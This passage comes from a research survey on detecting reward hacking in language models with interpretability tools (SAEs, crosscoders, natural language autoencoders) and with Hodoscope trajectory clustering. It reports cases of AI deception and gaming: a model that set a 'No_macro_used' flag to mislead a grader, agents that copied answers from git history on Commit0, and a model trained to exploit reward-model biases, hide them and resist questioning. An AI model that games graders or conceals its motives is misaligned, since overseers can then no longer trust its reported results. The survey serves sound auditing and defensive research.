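Following features inside the model being trained is harder, because its activations change as it learns. Training a separate SAE for each checkpoint does not solve this, since feature 500 in one SAE has no relation to feature 500 in another. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one shared SAE on activations from all the checkpoints. They then froze it and measured how far each feature drifted by subtracting its average activation before reinforcement learning from its average at the last checkpoint. Because the shared SAE is trained on activations from late checkpoints too, it can learn a feature for something that only the later model does. Gemma's SAE, by contrast, came from a model that had no part in the Diplomacy training.

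They applied this to 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model being trained on mathematics. Only about ten features changed substantially. The features that grew mostly represented formatting and layout, such as the edges of mathematical notation, breaks between steps and arithmetic operators. Features for the things and units mentioned in the problems weakened. About 86% of the total growth happened in the first 50 training steps.

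Much of the early improvement came from presenting answers in a format the grader could read. When Du and colleagues added the directions of the growing features to the original model's activations, the share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy changed much less when they scored answers regardless of format. Using a required format is not reward hacking, but this result shows that a search for growing features is likely to find formatting first. If a model learns an exploit and a new format at the same time, the exploit's features may rank some way below those for the format.

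The method could also miss an exploit that begins partway through a solution. Du and colleagues describe taking activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so a feature that becomes active only when the model starts to cheat might show no drift there. Similarly, comparing only the first and last checkpoints could miss a behaviour that appears and then disappears during training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared the 50 top-ranked features at successive checkpoints and found much more turnover in reinforcement learning than in training on example answers.

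Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a more safety-related feature, found in the trained model's own activations. Over training, this feature for "fake or suspicious content" became more active on test scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. In one scenario, the model normally refused to train on user data marked "do not use", but when researchers suppressed the feature, it used the data while acknowledging that this violated the policy.

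This feature concerns the model's recognition that it is being tested, not reward hacking. It does show that a feature's growth can lead to a safety-relevant finding, and that steering can test whether the feature affects behaviour. However, without steering, the features Anthropic studied only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned.

### Looking for features that go with high reward

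Since reward hacking earns a high reward, an obvious approach is to look for features that distinguish high-reward text from low-reward text. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, tried this on 2,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning, half with a high reward and half with a low one. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and measured how well the two halves separated with the silhouette score,

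$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is an item's average distance from others in its own group and $b$ is its average distance from the other group. An item with $a = 2$ and $b = 10$ scores 0.8, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

With all the features, the average score was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 when the researchers kept only the features that individually separated the two halves and projected them onto a two-dimensional map. But this separation largely reflected whether the solution was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the low-reward texts. A classifier using only the length and two signs of completeness reached an AUC of 0.70, and one using the words of the text reached 0.75 on new examples. A general-purpose SAE for the same model did not separate the halves, even after a similar selection of features. Nagilla and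 colleagues conclude that their own SAE had mostly fitted the particular texts it was trained on.

A reward can also be decomposed directly. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, started with a model's responses before and after training on human preferences, and trained a separate network to give the later responses higher scores. This network estimates what the training rewarded. An SAE on its last layer then splits each score into contributions from features:

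$$\hat R = c + \sum_i \omega_i f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $\omega_i$ is its effect on the score. If a feature has $\omega_i = 0.5$ and an activity of 4, it adds 2 points.

Beigi and colleagues identified the hacking features using a small set of responses already known to be hacked. They selected features whose average contribution to these responses was positive and more than two standard deviations above normal. These features detected hacked responses with a precision above 90%, but only for known types of hack, including excessive length and unnecessary refusals. The decomposition uses no hacking labels, so an analyst could instead examine the features that add most to the score and judge whether the designers would have wanted to reward them. This would be closer to discovering unanticipated hacks, though it would still depend on how well the network had reconstructed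 the reward.

### SAEs trained on steps of reasoning

Several groups have trained SAEs on whole steps of a model's reasoning instead of single tokens. They found behaviours such as checking earlier work and changing approach, but did not report any reward hacking. This is not strong evidence against the method, because they mostly studied ordinary mathematics problems and did not set out to give the models anything to exploit.

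Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, trained an SAE with 2,048 features, without labels, on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's activations at the breaks between steps. To find the features for reflection and backtracking, they had GPT-5 label each step as reflection, backtracking or something else. The model took 90.5 reflective steps on a set of competition problems, and steering along the reflection direction could lower that number to 58.6 or raise it to 166.9.

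They also looked for a behaviour without such labels. They searched for combinations of features that lowered the entropy of the model's next-token predictions,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Steering with the resulting features cut reflective steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while accuracy fell by one question in 30. Zhang and colleagues present this as the discovery of a new behaviour, confidence. But they had chosen low entropy as the goal in advance, so what they discovered was which features produced it. A similar search for reward hacking would need a measurable goal that separates hacking from honest success, and the reward alone does not provide one.

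Another difficulty is that a step repeats much of what came before it. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the network that reconstructs each step access to all the earlier text, so the features only need to carry what the step adds. For example, if a number in the current step came from the question, the features need to indicate which number to copy but not the number itself. This could be useful where the prompt describes the exploits, as in the UK AI Security Institute's environment, because the features would be less likely to reflect the description. The paper tested the method on other properties, including whether a step was correct. On one set of school mathematics problems, classifiers trained on the features with labelled examples predicted this with 79% to 81% accuracy, compared with 70%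 for a simple baseline.

The number of features in an SAE affects how stable its results are and what they can reveal. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) averaged activations over each sentence and used SAEs with only 5 to 50 features, which behave much like a clustering method. When they retrained a 15-feature SAE five times, an average of 93.3% of features had a close match in another run, compared with about 30% reported for large SAEs. People who labelled the features independently agreed with the automatic names for 14 of the 15. But the researchers chose so few features to capture the main kinds of reasoning and leave out incidental detail, so a rare exploit would probably not get its own feature.

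Venhoff and colleagues' other main result suggests that an exploit might not need a new feature. They steered models from before reasoning training towards particular kinds of reasoning, at moments chosen with the help of the trained model. For models trained only with reinforcement learning, steering around 5% to 12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the improvement on mathematics. For models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, it recovered only 11%. Reinforcement learning therefore seems mainly to have taught the models when to use abilities they already had. If the same is true of reward hacking, an analyst who looks only for new features could miss an exploit in which the model has learned to take familiar actions, such as ending a process or reading a file's history, at the wrong moment.

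## Auditing a trained model for behaviours nobody has named

Following features through training requires saved checkpoints. Someone auditing a finished model, such as another company's open release, may have only the final weights and may not know which behaviours to look for. Researchers have tried comparing such a model with another model, ranking its features by their effect on its output, and translating its activations into ordinary text.

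### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

A crosscoder gets around the lack of a shared coordinate system between two separately trained models by learning one dictionary of features for both. It works like an SAE, except that each feature has a direction in each model. Both models read the same text, which gives activations $h^A$ and $h^B$, and the crosscoder computes a single set of amounts $f_j$ from which it rebuilds both:

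$$\hat h^A = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^A, \qquad \hat h^B = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^B.$$

The directions can differ in length. A feature with a long direction in model A and a very short one in model B mostly describes something in A. The usual measure of this is

$$r_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^A\rVert}{\lVert d_j^A\rVert + \lVert d_j^B\rVert}.$$

Equal lengths give 0.5, lengths of 3 and 1 give 0.75, and a feature that exists only in A gives 1.

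Ordinary crosscoders rarely learn features that belong to only one model, because training favours shared features, which reduce the error for both models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found this when they compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Even among the 500 features most specific to Llama, $r_j$ averaged 0.89, so a typical feature's direction in Qwen was still about an eighth as long as its direction in Llama.

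Their solution, published in February 2026, is to divide the dictionary in advance into a part for A, a part for B and a shared part $S$. Apart from an auxiliary term, training then minimises

$$\Big\lVert h^A - \sum_{j \in A \cup S} f_j\, d_j^A \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert h^B - \sum_{j \in B \cup S} f_j\, d_j^B \Big\rVert^2 .$$

A feature in A's part never helps to rebuild $h^B$, so training does not push it to become shared. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than two older designs, but it usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider that a good trade-off for a safety audit, since an auditor can test and discard a spurious feature but has no way to recover a missed one.

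For the real models, the researchers used a dictionary of 131,072 features and reserved 5% of them, more than 6,500, for features exclusive to one model. One of Qwen's exclusive features controlled alignment with the views of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it answered more truthfully when the researchers suppressed the feature and wrote propaganda when they amplified it. A feature exclusive to Llama made the model assert American superiority. The researchers also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, and found another feature for Communist Party alignment in the DeepSeek model. GPT-OSS had a feature that controlled its refusals to reproduce copyrighted material, and amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

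### How they checked the exclusive features

Jiralerspong and Bricken steered both models with the two main political features on 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the responses. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. When they steered on prompts about other countries, the models still brought up the Chinese Communist Party or American superiority. This suggests the features are specific to those subjects and do not represent propaganda or national pride in general.

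In another check, which did not use the crosscoder, the researchers trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used the map to translate a feature's direction, steered each model with its own version, and had a judge rate the similarity of the results from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a feature that does not transfer scores 5, as all the political features did. A poorly fitted map would also produce high scores, and Jiralerspong and Bricken treat the score as a proxy. A high score does not mean that the other model lacks the concept, since Llama may well represent the Communist Party's views in some other way.

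The results were fairly repeatable for broad features. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs and the American one in four. Two of the runs used smaller exclusive parts. The other three differed only in their random starting point, and the American feature appeared in two of them, as did the narrower features about subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong.

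Most features in the exclusive parts did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. To find the ones that did, the researchers first selected features whose automatic descriptions sounded concerning, so the search relied on a prior idea of what is worth worrying about. Earlier research had also led them to expect the political features. They describe only copyright refusal as a difference they had not known about, and OpenAI may have known about it already.

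None of these features concerns reward hacking, and the set-up was not well suited to finding it. The crosscoder was trained on web pages and chat conversations, which probably contain few attempts to game a test suite. An auditor looking for exploits would have to add training data from environments where exploits might occur, in the form of agent trajectories. If both models had learned the same exploit, its feature would probably be among those the models share, just as Hodoscope shows no difference in density when every group of agents behaves alike.

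The most natural comparison for finding reward hacking is between a model before and after reinforcement learning, but the dedicated crosscoder may be weakest there. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that it can struggle to isolate features when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. They suggest that comparing models this way could have flagged the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, although that update also changed an existing model. The shared SAE that Du and colleagues trained on successive checkpoints seems a better fit for such cases.

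A simpler option is to compare individual neurons, the units inside a model's layers, between a fine-tuned model and its base version. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron has an obvious counterpart and there is no dictionary to learn. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons this way in models with planted faults, including backdoors, and report that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

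### Ranking features by their effect on the output

A feature can differ greatly between two models without causing the behaviour an auditor cares about. Researchers at OpenAI faced this problem when they used SAEs to compare a model before and after harmful fine-tuning. They selected the features whose activity changed most, steered the model with each one, and had a judge grade the responses. Testing every feature this way was impractical, so they could have missed features that caused the behaviour but changed less.

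In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, proposed ranking features by their estimated contribution to a particular completion, meaning the text that the model writes after a prompt. Suppose the researchers reset one feature to its usual level while the model reads the prompt. If the loss $L$ on the completion rises, the completion has become less probable, so the feature was helping to produce it. Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for every feature, and their SAEs typically have two million. They approximate it with a gradient instead:

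$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((h_t - \bar h)\cdot d_i\big).$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar h$ is the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_t$. If the activation is 2 units above average along $d_i$, and the loss falls by 0.3 for each further unit, then $\delta_{i,t} = 0.6$. A feature at its average level scores zero, even if it could strongly affect the completion when active. The estimate is accurate only when the slope of the loss stays roughly constant between the feature's average level and its level at token $t$.

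To focus on one behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing take two completions of the same prompt, $C$ with the behaviour and $C'$ without it, and subtract the scores. The prompt's activations are the same in both cases, so the difference simplifies to

$$\delta_{i,t}^{C} - \delta_{i,t}^{C'} = -\big((g_t^{C} - g_t^{C'})\cdot d_i\big)\big((h_t - \bar h)\cdot d_i\big).$$

A feature ranks highly if it is active while the model reads the prompt and makes $C$ more probable relative to $C'$. The ranking averages this over the prompt's tokens and many pairs of completions.

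Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned in other ways too, and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. They used 35 pairs of completions for the first model and 148 for the second. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour than the top 100 by activation difference did, and their average effect was larger. The researchers point out that this is to be expected, because attribution selects features for their effect on the completions.

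The same feature came first in both rankings. Steering a well-behaved model with it also caused more bad behaviour than steering with any other feature tested, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The texts that activated it most were mostly political arguments, but steering with it produced aggressive and incendiary writing, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature. An auditor who had read only the political texts would have little reason to connect it with a model that agrees too readily. But strong steering may exaggerate the feature's role, since a judge would probably mark incendiary text as misaligned whatever had caused the original failure.

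Attribution explains a failure that someone has already found. It ranks features using completions sorted by whether they show the behaviour, so someone must first describe the behaviour. Developers could instead sort completions by reward, which requires no description, but features for complete and well-formatted solutions would then probably rank highly, as they did in the mathematics study by Nagilla and colleagues. Attribution on the prompt could also miss an exploit that first arises partway through the solution.

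### Translating activations into text

With crosscoders and SAEs, an auditor has to interpret features one at a time. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation directly into a few short paragraphs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes an NLA with two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token and writes an explanation. The activation reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads the explanation and tries to recover the activation.

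If $z$ is an explanation sampled from the verbalizer $AV$, and $AR(z)$ is the activation that the reconstructor recovers from it, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)} \big[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert_2^2\big].$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average activation and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the share is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

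This objective doesn't require the explanation to be readable or true. A verbalizer could get a high reward by using a private code, which would itself be reward hacking. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both modules on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be attending to at the end of a passage, and they penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from this starting point. To test for a hidden code, they paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

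The method's main attraction for an auditor is that they don't have to ask it a question. Other researchers have trained models to answer questions about activations, but someone has to think of the question, and its wording can suggest the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such models, simple rewordings of the questions shifted the models' scores by up to 10%.

### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

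An example close to reward hacking comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one and set a variable called `No_macro_used` to `True` at the top of its script. The model's written output contained no reasoning about this, but the NLA explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead the grader.

A careful reader could have caught this case from the script alone, which contained both a macro and a statement that there was none. The explanations add a possible motive, but it is harder to establish that the activations represented that motive. The verbalizer is a language model, so it could infer deception from an activation that encodes only the false statement.

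Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of reasoning further in a toy experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Its NLA explanations did mention it, along with a suspicion that this was an alignment test. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation for one token of the prompt, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and steered with the difference:

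$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

The model gave odd numbers more often than it did when steered with a random vector, and it still always answered with a number. Nothing in the edit referred to odd numbers, so the edit probably changed how the model represented the reward and not just which answer it favoured. But the reward was written in the prompt, so there was little to discover. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

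### Invented details and independent checks

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text the model has read. In one case, the model read a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, and the explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the couplet. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims which recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. All these tests concern claims about the text, and an invented claim about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch.

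The researchers therefore treat explanations as hypotheses and look for other evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced vodka with champagne, the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples combined a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. The replies in the wrong language were noticeable without an NLA, but the NLA helped the researchers find the cause.

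Another check used SAE features. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had already worked out the answer, and they referred to deception only at the token where it gave that answer. An analysis of how SAE features influenced the output also indicated that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 beforehand and relied on it more than on the tool's result. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. An auditor who read only the word "deception" might have wrongly concluded that it had.

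The researchers couldn't observe some beliefs, so they tested whether the explanations changed when those beliefs should. They searched the explanations for signs that the model thought it was being evaluated. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports such signs on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The signs became more common when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was in a test, and tended to become less common when they made prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that NLAs can detect an unspoken belief, but the result depended on a grader set up to look for that particular belief.

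The same experiment shows that an NLA can easily miss something brief. The researchers read only 50 random tokens per transcript, and on one evaluation this detected awareness less often than reading the model's output did, because the model expressed it in a small part of a long response. A random sample of 50 tokens would miss an exploit that takes up 1% of a trajectory about 60% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). Reading every token is rarely practical, since the verbalizer generates around 500 tokens for each activation. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce about five million tokens of explanation, and the Diplomacy trajectories were 50,000 tokens long.

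### The auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic created a model that allows a more direct comparison of auditing tools. It first trained the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. This is a form of reward hacking because the model aims for a high score from flawed graders even when this makes its answers worse for users. An auditor succeeds by finding the single motive behind the odd behaviours.

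Four human teams played the original game, and later studies gave the same model to AI agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The SAE may have helped mainly by letting agents search for incriminating documents. That would be much less useful for auditing a model whose training data are secret, or whose behaviour emerged from reinforcement learning without any document describing it.

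Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both an SAE and an NLA on generic text. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use the SAE, the NLA or a search of the training data. According to Anthropic, agents that had the NLA but no access to the training data identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of audits. Agents with neither succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and found explanations that described this as exploiting a known bias of reward models.

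The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. It mostly helped them connect a behaviour they had already seen to its motive, which is valuable but closer to diagnosis than to discovering a behaviour nobody has noticed.

Even the result on motives depended on some prior knowledge. The researchers chose a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often produced text about particular biases but never about the motive. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to train NLAs for several layers, and training one for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

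It is also unclear whether the motive came from the activations or from the verbalizer. The verbalizer started as a copy of the deceptive model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out this knowledge. This may not matter much for an audit, because the model had the knowledge either way. But the uncertainty weakens the case that a particular explanation describes what the model was computing at that token. Running the same verbalizer on activations from a model that had never seen the documents would help to show where the motive came from.

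Each audit has only a 12% to 15% chance of finding the motive, but a developer could run several. If the audits were independent, ten would have a 72% to 80% chance of finding it at least once. Most of the ten reports would still miss it, though, and in a real audit the developer would have no known answer to check the reports against.

### A second version of the game

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, made a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They also trained it to resist questioning about its aims. Afterwards, it almost never admitted to them, even when an automated interrogator had been told what they were. One text-only method, prompting the model to complete a passage about "the assistant" in the third person, revealed information about reward-model biases in 11.4% of samples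 from the original model but failed almost completely on the new one.

Sheshadri and colleagues got a more encouraging result from an SAE trained without the synthetic documents than Anthropic did in its NLA experiments. They summed each feature's activity at the token that opens the assistant's turn, over all the prompts in one of their datasets, and examined the top 20 features. One was active when the model exploited several quite different biases, such as adding needless decimal places, recommending films or urging people to vote, and also on the documents about the Oxford study. In Anthropic's experiments, the SAE had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

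A shared feature like this could help an auditor group odd behaviours that seem unrelated. However, in the original Llama model the feature activated mostly on text about chemistry and technology, and sometimes on text about machine learning, so its usual description would not have led an auditor to suspect reward hacking. Sheshadri and colleagues also knew which biases to look for when they interpreted it. They did not run a new game, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team to win.

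### Anthropic's view in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards tools of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and now prioritises research likely to help safety work within about 18 months. One reason is that models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

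## What can be found from the text alone

Tools that read activations need access to a model's weights and often a lot of computation. They are worth using only if they reveal hacking that a careful reader of the trajectories would miss. Hodoscope, which Zhong and colleagues released in April 2026, is one of the most thorough attempts to find unlisted exploits from text. It helps a human reviewer decide which of many thousands of actions to read.

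### How Hodoscope chooses what to read

Hodoscope splits each trajectory into actions, which are single tool calls with their results. A language model summarises each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why it seems to have done it. The model is prompted to leave out file names, libraries and the content of any output. If an agent prints lines 360 to 380 of a file in Django, the first line of the summary should be "Read a range of lines from a source file". Without this step, actions tend to group by software project instead of by purpose, much as raw activations group by word.

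An embedding model then turns each summary into a vector of 3,072 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm called t-SNE places these vectors on a two-dimensional map, trying to keep neighbours together. To estimate how densely a group $g$ fills each part of the map, Hodoscope puts a small hill at the position $x_i$ of each of the group's $n_g$ actions and adds up the hills:

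$$\hat f_g(p) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n_g}\frac{1}{2\pi h^2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert p-x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The width $h$ determines how far each action's influence reaches. The hill has 61% of its full height at a distance of $h$ and about 1% at $3h$. Hodoscope then subtracts the average density of the other groups to get the difference $\Delta_g$ defined earlier.

Regions where $\Delta_g$ is positive appear in red. t-SNE stretches some regions of the map and squeezes others, so a density means little by itself. But the distortion affects all the groups alike because they share one map. Zhong and colleagues use the result to decide what to read, not as a statistical test.

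A reviewer can click on points in the red regions or follow a suggested order. The first action in that order is the one with the highest weight $w$, which increases with $\Delta_g$. Each later choice is the action with the highest score

$$\text{score}(i) = w\big(\Delta_g(x_i)\big)\cdot\min_{j\in S}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert,$$

where $S$ is the set of actions already chosen. An action with a weight of 0.9 at a distance of 0.5 from the nearest chosen action scores 0.45, and beats one with a weight of 0.2 at a distance of 2, which scores 0.4. A near-duplicate of an action already chosen scores almost nothing, so the reviewer moves on to other kinds of behaviour.

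Processing 11,855 actions, each about 11,000 characters long, cost about $35. The method needs no access to weights, so outsiders can apply it to closed models if they have the trajectories.

### The flaw in Commit0

The Commit0 benchmark removes most of the code from a software project, and an agent has to write it again. Zhong and colleagues compared the actions of 15 models on this benchmark and found a cluster of MiniMax-M2.5 commands that read the git history. These commands made up 163 of the model's 940 actions. The researchers read some of them and found that the agent was looking for earlier versions that still contained the original code, and copying it.

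They told the benchmark's maintainers, who removed the old versions from the history and ran the models again. The scores of five models fell:

| Model | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, and each of the other models lost two. A loss of two tasks could easily be chance for any one model, and the published table includes no unaffected models to show how much scores change from run to run. The evidence is much stronger for MiniMax-M2.5, because its score fell further and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, as one would expect if it had been copying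 code and now had to write it.

Repairing the environment measures how much the loophole contributed to the score, so it is a better check than asking a judge whether the git commands looked suspicious. The repair was possible because the exploit depended on one feature of the environment that the maintainers could remove.

### How much reading it saved

Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed exploit. They used fixed rules to identify exploits and averaged the count over ten runs, each on a random half of the data.

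| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The random results mostly reflect how common the exploits were. If a share $p$ of actions are exploits, a random search takes about $1/p$ actions to find one. The shares were 17.3%, 1.1% and 3.3%, which gives 6, 91 and 30 expected actions. On Commit0, the exploit was common enough that reading at random would have found it almost as quickly as Hodoscope did. Hodoscope saved the most reading on ImpossibleBench, where the exploit was rarest.

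Comparing groups mattered less than the method's design suggests. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, reading from the densest parts of the target group's own map worked about as well as comparing groups, because the exploit was one of the target group's most common behaviours. On ImpossibleBench, the comparison made a large difference, although the results without it varied greatly between runs.

Removing the summaries hurt the method most on SWE-bench, where it did no better than reading at random. The summariser's quality seems to matter less. With GPT-4o-mini and an older embedding model, both from 2024, the first exploit appeared at positions 2, 2 and 4. HDBSCAN did worse than Hodoscope on all three testbeds, even though the researchers had tuned it with labels.

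These figures probably make discovery look easier than it is. They count actions only within the group known to contain the exploit, whereas a reviewer starting on Commit0 would have 15 models to choose from. The rules also flag an exploit as soon as it appears, but a human might dismiss a `git log` command as routine, as the judge did in the SWE-bench case. The researchers needed less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions for each discovery, but they knew a lot about one of the testbeds, since Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench.

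### What Hodoscope can miss

Hodoscope needs a comparison group and shows no difference when every group behaves alike. If all the models use an exploit equally often, comparing one model's actions across several benchmarks might still reveal it, because the loophole would exist in only one benchmark.

Clustering may also miss very rare exploits because, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, a behaviour found in a single run may not form a visible cluster. An unusual cluster may also reflect something harmless, such as a model's debugging habits, so a person still has to judge each one.

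The summaries probably hide some exploits too. They leave out names and values so that similar actions cluster together, but an exploit may consist of one suspicious value in an otherwise ordinary edit. They also include a guess at why the agent acted, which could be based on a false explanation from the agent. Reviewers can still read the original action, but they have little reason to if its cluster looks harmless.

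### Using what was found to improve judges

A reviewer who has found an exploit can describe it to a judge, which can then check every trajectory. Zhong and colleagues added six examples found with Hodoscope to the prompts of several judges. This raised the AUC of the weak GPT-4o-mini and lowered that of GPT-5.4-mini. At a threshold where 5% of honest trajectories trigger an alarm, the examples raised the share of hacked trajectories that GPT-4.1 caught from 36.3% to 43.7%, but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's share from 86.0% to 58.0%. GPT-4o-mini caught none with or without the examples, so its higher AUC made no difference at this threshold.

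Giving new examples to a separate judge may be safer than giving them to a strong general one, but the researchers did not test this.

Judges also do better when they can compare trajectories. In January 2026, Deshpande and colleagues had judges read trajectories from their TRACE benchmark one at a time or in groups of up to ten. GPT-5.2 scored an F1 of 45% when it read them singly and 63% when it read them in groups. The judges did not receive the list of 54 kinds of hack, so they relied on a general idea of reward hacking. They were also better at naming the kind of hack when 90% of the group was benign than when 25% was, which is encouraging for finding exploits that are still uncommon.

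The judges did much worse on hacks that they could recognise only by knowing the context. Their scores for naming the kind of hack ranged from about 0.6 to 0.95 for changes to tests and similar tampering, but from 0 to 0.4 for leaked information and misuse of tools. The Commit0 exploit resembles the second group, because reading a project's history is cheating only when the history contains the answer. Newer judges may do better than those available in January.

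### Hacking that the text may hide

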